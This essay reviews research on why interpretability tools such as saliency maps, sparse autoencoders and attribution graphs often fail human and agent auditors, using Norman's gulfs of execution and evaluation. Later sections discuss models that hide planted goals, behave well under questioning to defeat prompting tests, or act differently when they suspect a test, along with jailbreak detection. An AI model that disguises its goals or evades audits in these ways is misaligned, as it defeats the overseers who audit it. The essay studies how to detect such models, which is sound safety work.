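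Participants gave a sound model median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 with the three kinds of map tested, and gave a model trained on wrong labels 1, 2 and 1. They also rejected a model whose top layer the researchers had reset to its untrained state, and one tested on breeds absent from its training data. In all three cases, they relied mostly on the visibly wrong predictions rather than the maps.

For the wrong labels, at least, the maps may not have been worth using, although this looks like a clear case of unused explanations. In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of the same picture from a model that had learned the picture's correct label and a model that had learned a wrong one. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, on a measure where 1 means identical. A better display would not help a reader find such a small difference.

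The remaining fault is a better test of the gulf. One model had learned to recognise the background instead of the dog, and in the researchers' tests on a related classifier the maps highlighted the background. Most participants who saw this model noted that the map hadn't highlighted the part of the image they expected. But their median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, and some still recommended the model. They had perceived the map and interpreted it well enough to see something odd, but many failed to evaluate it because they weren't sure what it implied for the decision. Adebayo and colleagues add that people can check a dog's breed themselves, so it is unclear whether they would rely so much on predictions in an unfamiliar task.

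Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, showed people a model's predictions about photographs of faces, with attribution maps that were random or came from either a good model or one trained on misleading data. None of the maps significantly changed how accurate people were, how much they trusted the predictions or how well they understood the model. If people trust a prediction equally with a sound map and a random one, they are probably making little use of the map.

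### Nearest neighbours instead of highlights

Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested an interface meant to narrow Norman's two gulfs, for which they cite Hutchins and colleagues. In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, they argue that physicians think in higher-level concepts than the features an attribution map scores. Their model sorted single heartbeats on an electrocardiogram into four types. The ordinary interface showed the predicted type, its probability and highlights on the parts of the trace that mattered most. The new one found the 50 most similar heartbeats in the training data, based on the model's last hidden layer, and let users see their types and overlay their traces.

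Eleven physicians and three medical students worked through 12 heartbeats with each interface, and the model was wrong about four of each 12. The table shows the average share of cases in which participants agreed with the model.

| Interface | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights and probability | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Nearest neighbours and an editor | 0.67 | 0.50 |

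With the highlights, participants accepted the model's prediction more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Seven started towards the correct answer and then found reasons for the model's incorrect one. One said that a beat didn't look normal, saw that the model had labelled it normal, and then persuaded herself that it was by pointing to features of the trace. Many found the highlights obscure, and one asked, "what are they trying to get at?" When participants couldn't use the explanation, they still had the prediction on the screen and tended to accept it.

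Participants could reason about the neighbours in clinical terms. They could see, for instance, that the normal heartbeats among the neighbours had a small wave that the patient's trace lacked. When the neighbours' traces varied widely, all 14 participants gave the prediction less weight. This is good evidence that a display in the reader's own terms can improve judgement, though it comes from 14 people and four wrong predictions per interface, and participants varied a great deal.

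The editor was meant to narrow the gulf of execution. It let users stretch, compress, amplify or dampen part of a heartbeat and see how the prediction changed. Ten participants used it to test ideas about the model, but their agreement with wrong predictions stayed about the same. In this task, the improvement came from narrowing the gulf of evaluation.

### Experts in front of feature pages

In newer studies, participants read the features of sparse autoencoders. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) gave five PhD students half an hour to explore a model that sorted news articles by topic. The students all worked on interpretability or explainability. Each of the autoencoder's 6,144 features had a page with snippets of text that activated it, a box for trying new text, and charts relating the feature to the model's predictions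 and errors.

The students liked the tool, but several of their complaints concerned the gulf of evaluation. The snippets contained only a few words on either side of the strongest token, so some students couldn't tell what the feature represented. On pages with many errors, they couldn't tell whether the model had misclassified an article or the article's label in the dataset was wrong. Interpretations were also difficult to check. If a user copied a snippet into the test box, the feature could respond differently, because words outside the snippet had influenced the original result. A button that opened the whole article would solve much of this. It wouldn't resolve some students' doubts about the autoencoder itself, which one of them thought was not very good.

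Kim and colleagues measured how well experts judge automatic labels. The three participants had one to three years of experience in interpretability. Each feature came with labels from three language models and 20 example texts, some of which appeared on the page. The experts had to decide whether the labels fitted the examples and, if not, whether the labels were wrong or the feature had no coherent pattern.

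The experts took 45 to 56 seconds per feature to judge the labels. At that rate, one person would need more than 200 hours to judge all 16,384 features in the dictionary, so the system used a trained classifier to extend each expert's judgements to the rest. The classifier's judgements matched a reference set much less closely than the experts' own did, scoring between 0.23 and 0.29 compared with 0.60 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement. One of the researchers had compiled the reference set with help from Claude Opus 4.8, so the scores measure agreement with that researcher's view rather than with an independent truth.

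Many dashboards display an automatic score for each feature's label, and a busy auditor might reasonably use it to decide which features to trust. A rule that relied on such scores caught only 10% of the incoherent features and passed 58% of them as well explained, while the experts caught between 67% and 87%. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes structural shortcuts in the public evaluation data that can inflate these scores, which is one possible reason the rule did so poorly.

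Two of the three experts largely disregarded the scores, and the third consulted them but never changed a judgement as a result. All three understood the scores, and on this evidence they were right to make little use of them.

The labels influenced one expert more than the scores did. This expert looked at the phrases the labels had in common before reading the example texts. For one feature, the common phrase was "missing". The expert searched the texts for that idea, found few matches and marked the labels as inadequate. The expert later noticed wording such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. The same thing happened with two more features. The other two experts read the texts first and had no such reversals. Three people are too few to establish a rule, but Neuronpedia puts the label at the top of the page, so its users may also read the label first.

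Experts can also misread a feature's inactivity. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows dashboards for eight features whose labels scored above 0.9 but which never responded to new texts resembling their examples. For three of the eight, the cause may be how the new texts began. An auditor who trusts such a label will expect the feature to be active whenever its subject comes up, and may conclude from its inactivity that the model isn't representing the subject. This is the same error as reading the first applicant's 0 as proof that postcode doesn't matter. Some labels would mislead even the most careful reader, because the problem is in the evidence and not the display.

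### Grouping the parts of an attribution graph

Attribution graphs require still more interpretation, because one graph can contain very many features. The reader has to gather related features into groups, usually called supernodes, before they can recognise a line of reasoning in the graph. In a standard exercise, a model has to name the capital of the state that contains a certain city. To see that the model first works out the state, the reader has to recognise which features represent that state and treat them as one.

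Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, call this step time-intensive and give it to a language model, which sorts the features by their descriptions. The model produced a group for the intermediate state in 97 of 100 prompts, and by automatic measures its groups were as interpretable as human-made ones. Patel and colleagues then had it annotate 1,000 graphs of completions to Wikipedia text, and used a second model to select the ones worth a person's attention. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) also tries to reduce the work of labelling groups, and *ADAG* (2026) has Claude Opus 4.6 summarise the descriptions of each group to make them easier for people to read.

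All three move the system towards the reader, as Norman would recommend, but they also put another layer of automatic interpretation between the reader and the model. Patel and colleagues' groups depend on the descriptions of single features, so a label like the one about web development could put a feature in the wrong group, where a reader would be less likely to notice the mistake. Measuring how interpretable a group is also doesn't test whether someone who reads the graph will reach the right conclusion about the model.

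### Displays that feel easy and mislead

A display can feel easier to use without teaching its readers more. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a web page that lets people with no background in AI use the logit lens and activation patching, a technique that copies an activation from one prompt's run into another's to see whether the output changes. A study of 61 people compared the page with an established interactive tutorial. PatchLens users reported less mental demand, with a median of 7 out of 10 against 8. They were also much more willing to experiment, and 21 of 32 wrote a prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 tutorial users.

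On a test about how language models produce text, PatchLens users answered 57% of the questions correctly and users of the other tool answered 67%. The difference was too uncertain to show which tool taught more. But PatchLens users rated their own understanding slightly higher, at 3.45 out of 5 against 3.30. They overrated it on six of the nine topics, while the other group did so on only one. These comparisons are descriptive, and the test did not ask anyone to audit a model, but they do show that users' effort does not always match their understanding.

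Lincroft and colleagues give a reason this might happen with interpretability tools in particular. Each technique supports only a limited conclusion, and the output doesn't show the limit. If a patch changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", it shows only that one activation mattered for one pair of prompts. A researcher knows not to generalise from this, but a beginner could easily do so.

Studies of other kinds of explanation have found that how much people like an explanation is a poor guide to its value. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged whether a language model's answers were right. They rated their understanding of how the AI reached its answer highest when the explanation had no connection with how it did so. When they found a model's written reasoning helpful, they tended to believe the answer, whether or not it was correct. They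 trusted answers less if they found the reasoning unhelpful, and this improved their judgments because most of those answers were wrong.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) asked people who score sleep recordings how much they trusted different methods. On average, they gave 8.4 to their own manual scoring, 7.3 to an AI system without explanations, and 8.8 to one with them. The ratings alone can't show whether the higher trust was deserved. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. When the model was wrong, they did best with the displays they liked and trusted least.

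These findings complicate the claim that the gulfs explain non-use. Hutchins and colleagues expect a user to feel effort when a gulf is wide, but someone who instantly misreads a display has made very little. The gulf therefore feels narrow, and the person keeps using the tool without having learned what they needed to know. A wide gulf leads to non-use only if the user notices the difficulty. In Kaur and colleagues' study, two of the 11 data scientists noticed it and lost faith in the tool, while most of the others carried on.

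The labels on Norman's refrigerator were also clear but misleading. His wider theory, which includes the system image, can therefore explain why people confidently misread a tool's output. But in such cases it predicts that people will use the output too much, while the hypothesis about auditors is that they use it too little.

Ease and accuracy sometimes go together. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people who were more confident that they understood the plots also tended to read them more accurately (correlation 0.49). In the experiment on false trust, explanations that argued both for and against an answer received a helpfulness rating of 72.4%, and people who found them helpful were the most accurate of all. But a researcher who asks only how easy a display felt can't tell whether a reader crossed the gulf or misread the display, so the study also needs questions with known answers, such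 as whether the lender's model uses postcode.

A designer could make the postcode mistake less likely by printing the comparison next to the number, for example "0, compared with an applicant outside the district". Lincroft and colleagues similarly put a technique's limits beside its results, reasoning that people won't read a warning placed elsewhere. The note would make the map slower to read, and some users might like it less, but it would give the auditor a reason to look at an applicant from inside the district before clearing the lender.

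## When the display is clear but the evidence is weak

A note beside the lender's postcode figure helps because the figure is correct. Nearly all of Norman's examples also start with a correct reading, and the user only has to work out the answer from it. A bather who puts a hand in the water learns its real temperature, and the meter on Hutchins and colleagues' tank shows the real level.

An interpretability tool can be wrong about the target model. The model produces a behaviour, the tool computes an explanation of it, and the screen displays that explanation. The gulf of evaluation lies between the screen and the auditor. Faithfulness, the degree to which the explanation matches what produced the behaviour, depends on the tool's computation, so redesigning the screen can't improve it.

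Good design may even hide a fault. Suppose the float in the water tank sticks and then jumps, so that readings a minute apart run 40, 40, 40, 52 and 52 centimetres. Anyone who sees those readings will suspect the meter, but a display that shows only the average rate over the four minutes gives a plausible 3 centimetres a minute. A feature label can hide a fault in the same way when it reduces twenty inconsistent example texts to two clear words.

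*Pando* puts a mathematical limit on what any display can achieve. Let $Y$ be the model's decision on a new input $X$, $D$ the examples the auditor has already seen, $V$ the model's own explanation and $W$ the tool's output. Even for an ideal reader,

$$\text{gain in accuracy from } W \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where $I$ measures how much $W$ reveals about the decision beyond what the auditor could already work out. If $I$ is 0.02 nats, the natural unit of information, the tool can add at most 10 percentage points. If it is zero, the tool adds nothing. A new display only rearranges $W$, so it can't raise the ceiling. Premise 2, that the outputs carried information bearing on the verdict, amounts to a claim that $I$ was large enough to matter.

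### Maps that outlast the model

One way to check whether an explanation depends on a model is to destroy what the model has learned and see whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting from the output, and redrew the attribution maps after each step. By the end the network could no longer recognise anything, so a map of why it had recognised a bird should have lost its structure.

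Plain gradient maps did change, as did those of GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer. But Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, produced much the same map throughout. Its maps looked like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in any picture without using a model.

Integrated gradients, the method in the lender example, fell somewhere in between, partly because of its formula. Each attribution is an average gradient multiplied by $x_i - \bar{x}_i$. For a white digit on a black background, with a black baseline, that difference is zero at every background pixel. The map therefore shows values only on the digit, whatever the weights are. In the experiment, random weights scrambled the signs of the attributions almost at once, but maps of their absolute values still resembled the originals.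 A designer who wanted a simpler heat map might well drop the signs and use one colour that deepens with importance, which would hide the clearest evidence that the map had little to do with the model.

*Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) cites work by Yona and Greenfeld showing that the test's results depend on the data, so researchers can't rely on the test alone to compare methods.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have since done poorly on the same kind of check. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, the features received automatic interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. Even a random network passes along some information about which word it received, so an SAE could presumably find an interpretable feature for a single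 word, such as "dashboard".

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, every feature direction $d_i$ kept its random starting value throughout training. In a looser version, each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its start. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 when the researchers used features to edit a model's answers. Training could still shape the directions a good deal in the looser version, but with results this close, a high score is poor evidence that the model uses a feature.

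Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations out of 3,200 known features, so they could count how many an SAE found. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, the SAEs accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. An auditor relying on an SAE could therefore miss the features behind a behaviour that appears only when the conversation turns to specific legislation.

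*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. It argues that attribution, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks, and that researchers should test each finding against an explicit alternative. The features of a trained model may still be meaningful, but an auditor can't tell from a readable page and a high score whether they are looking at a feature of the model or an artifact of the method.

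### When two methods disagree

An auditor who doubts one attribution method can try another, but the two may give conflicting explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had found conflicts between them. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against the same denial in another.

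To measure such conflicts, the researchers compared the $k$ most important inputs from each method:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|A_k \cap B_k|}{k}$$

Here $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the two lists. If one method ranks income, postcode and age highest and the other ranks income, age and debt, they share two of three inputs, so their agreement is 0.67. A stricter version counts only inputs in the same position. Only income matches in that case, so the agreement is 0.33.

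Krishna and colleagues ran six methods on a network that predicted reoffending from seven facts about a defendant. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. On news articles, most pairs scored below 0.1 on the stricter measure of agreement. Some pairs did better. For example, two methods that delete parts of an image agreed closely about which parts mattered.

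Some of this conflict may be the kind of problem Norman described. Two methods can measure slightly different things and both be right, as the lender's map did with two different baselines. A display that stated what each method measures would then help. But disagreement also tended to grow with the complexity of the model, and Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so each method makes different errors. A user can't easily tell which of these causes a given disagreement. In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, people either described an arbitrary rule for settling disagreements, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to settle them.

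*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree, which lets developers adjust the amount of disagreement. Auditors would then see fewer conflicting explanations. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, so training away the disagreement would remove one of the few warnings auditors can see from outside.

### Looking for a fault nobody has named

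Auditors usually don't know what fault they are looking for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues recreated this situation with X-rays of hands in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They pasted a hospital's tag onto the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and the model learned to rely on the tag to estimate bone age. They did much the same with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. Then they compared each attribution map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. In the table, 1 means the two maps were identical.

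| Method | Bone age: model used the tag | Bone age: model ignored it | Dogs: model used the tag | Dogs: model ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dogs, the gradient maps pointed to the tag slightly more strongly when the model ignored the tag than when the model relied on it. An auditor who saw a map highlight the tag would have read the display correctly but learned almost nothing, because the map looks the same for a model that ignores the tag. When the inspected pictures had no tag, the maps did not reliably show that anything was wrong. With a blurred background in place of the tag, the methods worked poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

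Two hundred people then rated dog classifiers from 1 to 5 for deployment. Among those not warned about possible shortcuts, the faulty model's median rating was 4 with no explanation and fell only to 3, the middle of the scale, with any of three kinds of explanation. People who saw the most influential training images also gave the sound model a 3. Among people who were warned, only users of TCAV, a method that tests for a concept somebody has named in advance, went as low as 2.

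*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) was more hopeful, concluding that some methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. It introduced a measure that can compare explanations of any type. If a measure can detect a difference between explanations, a designer can try to make it visible, but there is nothing to display if the explanations don't differ.

*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a way to tell these cases apart. A simulated user, which is a model trained to predict the correct decision, receives exactly what a person would see, including the explanation. Colours and crowded pages don't hinder the model, so if the explanation doesn't improve its predictions, the explanation probably lacks the information. At Feedzai, a company that detects payment fraud, three popular explanation methods did not improve the decisions of professional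 analysts, who would have lost nothing by ignoring the explanations. Tests with simulated users supported this finding.

In their other experiment, people matched documents as a stand-in for assigning papers to reviewers. Those who saw highlights from the popular methods made worse decisions, though most found the highlights helpful. Highlights that marked similar passages in the two documents, without explaining anything about the model, led to better decisions than either the standard explanations or no explanation.

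### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

A tool can provide real information and still not be worth an auditor's time, if a method that takes less effort provides more. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on testing whether SAEs were useful for a task that people outside interpretability cared about. They chose detecting harmful requests, including those disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training.

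The competitor was a linear probe, about the simplest classifier there is. The two approaches compute

$$\text{probe: } w \cdot x + b \qquad \text{SAE probe: } \sum_{i \in S} w_i f_i + b$$

where $x$ is the activation vector, $f_i$ are the feature strengths and $S$ is a small set of features. The hope was that a few meaningful features would be less likely to latch onto accidents of the training data, and so would cope better with jailbreaks they had not met before.

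The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on new data. Training the SAE further on chat closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations also did worse, so some of the information about harmful intent was in the error term, the part of each activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

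SAEs did help in one way, by exposing accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and the team cleaned these up. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simple methods could uncover similar problems, and that adding SAEs to a set of ordinary probes did not consistently improve results. The DeepMind team made basic SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as one of its tools.

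Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected in a discussion of the report that even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers, so the experiment provided little evidence about SAEs in particular. Marks thought a fairer test would let a person read the features and decide which ones the classifier may use. The objection has some merit here because an auditor does read the features. But it doesn't address the discarded information, since a person can't select a feature that the dictionary lacks.

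Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, made a comparison closer to auditing. Model diffing looks for differences in behaviour between two models, such as successive releases. They compared two methods, using both models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. One method had a language model describe the differences and then grouped the descriptions. The other passed the answers through a separate model with an SAE and looked for features that were active more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

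The two methods did about equally well at predicting which model would behave in which way on new prompts, but their descriptions read quite differently. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model reported that the newer one used tables to organise information, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that make up a table in plain text. This is semantic distance again. A better label would remove it, but the SAE method would still only perform about as well as a method that needs no SAE.

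### When ignoring a tool is reasonable

Some invented numbers show how the existence of a better test changes what an auditor should do. Suppose that one model in ten is bad. A white-box tool flags 80% of bad models and 30% of good ones. A prompting test flags only 60% of bad models but just 2% of good ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged model is bad is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.3} \approx 0.23 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.02} \approx 0.77$$

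for the tool and the prompting test respectively. The tool catches more of the bad models, but good models are so common that its false alarms swamp its successes. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 80 bad ones and 270 good ones. A clearer display of the flag leaves all of these numbers where they were. If it makes the flag more convincing, more of the 270 good models will fail the audit.

An auditor could of course use both. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the results are as follows.

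| Prompting test | White-box tool | Models out of 1,000 | Chance that such a model is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Flag | 53 | 90% |
| Flag | No flag | 25 | 49% |
| No flag | Flag | 297 | 11% |
| No flag | No flag | 625 | 1% |

If the auditor rejects any model with more than a 20% chance of being bad, the prompting test decides every case and the tool never changes the verdict. An auditor who only has to give a yes or no can then skip the tool, and Norman's gulfs aren't needed to explain why. The tool is worth using if the auditor also has to report a level of confidence, since telling a developer 90% is very different from telling them 49%. It is also worth using if the stakes are so high that the auditor rejects anything above 5%, because a flag from the tool raises the chance that a model that passed the prompting test is bad from 4% to 11%.

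### Leads and disguises

A defender of the tools can accept this arithmetic and still object to how the auditor uses it, because a noisy output can suggest where to look even when it is often wrong. In every 1,000 models, the prompting test misses 40 bad ones, and the tool flags 32 of them. The tool flags 297 of the models that pass the prompting test, including those 32, so the auditor would have to investigate about nine to find each bad one. That is worth doing if an investigation takes an afternoon.

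The tool is more useful when a model has learned to behave well under questioning, because this disguise defeats the prompting test in particular. Suppose the test now catches 10% of bad models instead of 60%, while the tool still catches 80%. A model that passes the prompting test then has a 9% chance of being bad, hardly lower than before the test. If the tool flags that model, the chance rises to 21%, just over the auditor's limit, so the tool now changes some verdicts where before it changed none.

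Kempf and colleagues came across a similar case with one of their models, which had learned to assume that its user was a woman. Neither method detected the assumption, which never showed in the answers to the 1,000 prompts, but the researchers think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it. In AuditBench, too, white-box tools helped with some target models, although Sheshadri and colleagues found that scaffolded black-box tools did better overall.

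The most impressive evidence for reading internals comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models that had received extra training on some narrow subject, such as false facts about baking. For each one they compared activations before and after that training:

$$\delta = h^{\text{after}} - h^{\text{before}}$$

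They averaged this difference over the first few tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the subject. Then they turned the average into words, and also added it to the model's activations to steer what the model wrote. When asked for a joke, a model with false beliefs about baking began to write about cakes.

An auditing agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91% of them. An agent without the results identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. Anyone with both sets of weights could get much the same information, and the agent needed no elaborate interface to use it, so premise 2 is true for these models.

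But Minder and colleagues regard the traces as a kind of overfitting. All the training texts shared a subject, so the model could do well by keeping that subject slightly active all the time. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents could no longer reliably name even the general subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. A developer's model is much closer to the chat models than to the model trained on texts about cakes.

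*Pando* tests the point about disguise directly. Each of its 720 small models made decisions using a hidden rule. Some had learned to explain the rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a different rule. The table shows how accurately the agent predicted a model's further decisions when given each kind of extra information.

| Extra information | Truthful models | Silent models | Misleading models |
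|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

Asking the models worked best when they were truthful. When they misled, their explanations did harm, and the best source was relevance patching, a refined gradient-based attribution method. So internals mattered more when the models misled, as the defender predicts, but only with the right tool. SAE features and the logit lens added nothing reliable for any group.

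*Pando* suggests that relevance patching helped because it singled out the inputs that the rule used, while the logit lens scores depended mostly on which input it was. An auditor would find either output easy to read, but the lens output mostly described the subject of the decision and revealed little about its cause. Plain gradients also helped in *Pando*, and it may not be a coincidence that they had passed the test with random weights in 2018. The models in *Pando* were small and their rules artificial, so a gain of about four points doesn't show how much gradients could help an auditor of a frontier model.

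The idea that tools are good for leads has been tested less. *Would this change your answer?* re-examined four published cases in which natural language autoencoders had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, including the replies in Russian and the arithmetic problem in which the model silently ignored a calculator's wrong answer. Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone, and a lead is worth less if the auditor would have thought of it anyway. However, people who already knew the answers wrote those descriptions, which may have made the guessing easier.

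The same paper points out that developers most want these tools for questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed what a model did. The defender's argument is strongest for these questions, but the auditor can't do the calculation for them. The 80% and 30% in the example were invented. Measuring them for a real tool requires running it on models known to be bad and models known to be good, and the known bad ones are mostly models with planted behaviours. A designer could print the two rates next to every flag, much as the lender's map could print its baseline, but rates measured on models like the one that brought up cakes would make the tool look better than it is.

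## Questions that form during the investigation

Printing error rates beside a flag helps an auditor who already wants to know about the thing the flag detects. But many auditors start only with instructions to find out whether anything is wrong with a model, and they form more specific questions as they read. When they first open a tool, premise 3 of the gulf argument, that the auditor had a formed question, isn't yet true.

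Norman and colleagues measure the gulfs from the user's goal, so a display's semantic distance can't be measured until the user has decided what to learn from it.

### Kirsh's objections to the cycle

David Kirsh sets out this criticism in detail in *Interactivity and MultiMedia Interfaces*. He is a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, where Norman and colleagues developed the gulfs. Kirsh calls the seven stages the decision cycle, and says designers learned from them to show users their options and respond quickly to what users do. But he thinks the cycle leaves out much of what people do when they work.

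Kirsh's first objection is that people often act in order to find their goal, as when a writer works out the idea of an essay while writing it. His main example is a figure he had to prepare from a scanned image. The file was too large to email overseas, the background was blotchy, and the picture needed enhancing in ways he couldn't describe. He had used his photo-editing program only once before and didn't know how filters worked, so he didn't know that he could trace or sharpen the edges in the image. He was able to settle on an achievable goal and a plan only after trying the filters one by one and undoing each.

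Kirsh's second objection is that the cycle assumes users can recognise success, either because they know what the finished state looks like, as in noughts and crosses, or because they have a test for it. Kirsh couldn't picture the finished figure, and he had no fixed test because learning what the program could do changed what he would accept. A defender of the cycle might reply that he had a goal all along, a better figure, and was just gathering information. But each result altered that goal, so he had no fixed goal to compare results with, as Norman's last stage requires.

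Kirsh also objects that people rearrange their surroundings to make thinking easier. In one experiment, people counted 20 to 30 scattered coins of three kinds. They took about 20% longer when they could neither touch nor point than when they could point, and about 50% longer than when they could move the coins. Pointing cut errors by 60%, and moving the coins cut them by 80%. The goal was clear and anyone could see the coins, so a wide gulf can't explain the slow counting. Moving the coins helped because people could, for instance, group the quarters in fours instead of holding every partial sum in their heads.

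Norman's scheme can accommodate some actions that serve thinking. His letter-writer, for example, prints a draft just to see whether the paragraphs look right. But the letter-writer knows what the printout is for, whereas a Scrabble player who shuffles the tiles, another of Kirsh's examples, is hoping that a word will turn up.

Others had doubts about plans as well as goals. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) discusses the gulf of execution alongside anthropologist Lucy Suchman's argument that plans don't determine what people do. People use a plan as a resource and depart from it as circumstances change.

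### Exploring a model with no suspect in mind

The agents in AuditBench were trying to find the planted behaviour, but they had no question about any particular behaviour. Sometimes they didn't need one, because flattery and attempts to make the user emotionally attached appear in ordinary replies. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent reliably identified these through chat alone. But to find a bias that appears only in discussions of specific legislation, the auditor has to think of raising the subject.

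The feature list led one agent to ask PRISM-4 about AI regulation. Much like Kirsh with his filters, the agent found a question by looking at what the tool offered, so output can be useful to an auditor who has not yet formed a question. But other agents saw the feature for programming problems and carried on with generic questions. It's hard to say that the tool's language kept them from pursuing their question, because they had not yet formed the question that would have made the feature important.

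The experiments on hidden shortcuts in image models could have the same explanation. Adebayo and colleagues found attribution maps ineffective when users didn't know which fault to look for, but *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* measured a significant amount of information about such faults in the explanations. If both are right, premise 2 can hold while premise 3 fails, because the explanations contain the information but the reader doesn't know what to look for. A list of common faults might help such a reader more than a clearer map would.

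Kirsh's coin counters suggest another kind of help. An auditor could put two models' answers side by side, group features that seem to belong together, or sort transcripts by how strange they look. This may make a pattern easier to notice, even though it doesn't answer a question by itself. Neuronpedia's bookmarks and lists allow a little of this. In AuditBench, the agent received the feature list as finished text that was already filtered, though it could copy things into its research log.

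Exploration also makes non-use harder to measure. An auditor who opens forty dashboards and closes each after ten seconds may be failing to understand them, or may be exploring, as Kirsh did with the filters. A log of tool calls looks the same in both cases. To distinguish the two, a researcher would have to check whether the auditor's later questions drew on anything in the dashboards.

### Checking a suspicion and producing one

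Sheshadri and colleagues write that in an open-ended audit, checking whether evidence supports a hypothesis is easy, but finding the right hypothesis among a great many possibilities is hard.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's experiments with an evaluation agent, which builds tests for one named behaviour, and an investigator, which has to discover a hidden goal for itself. The evaluation agent distinguished models that had the behaviour from models that didn't in 88% of runs, and failed mostly on a few subtle or rare behaviours. The investigator succeeded in 13% of runs. The comparison is rough, because the two agents worked on different target models and the investigator's target had learned to hide its goal, but it shows why a single success rate for "auditing" can mislead.

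To find a hidden behaviour, an auditor has to propose the right hypothesis and then confirm it:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{propose}) \times P(\text{confirm} \mid \text{propose})$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the investigator could confirm a correct hypothesis 88% of the time. Given its 13% success rate, it would have proposed the correct hypothesis in about 15% of runs. A better display for checking hypotheses could then raise its success rate only to 15%, even if it made checking perfect, while doubling the rate at which it proposed the correct hypothesis would raise it to 26%.

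The gulf model describes well how an auditor checks a suspicion. An auditor who suspects a loyalty to Russia has to turn that suspicion into a query, run it and compare the result with the suspicion, which is almost exactly Norman's cycle. But the gulf model doesn't describe how the auditor came to suspect that loyalty.

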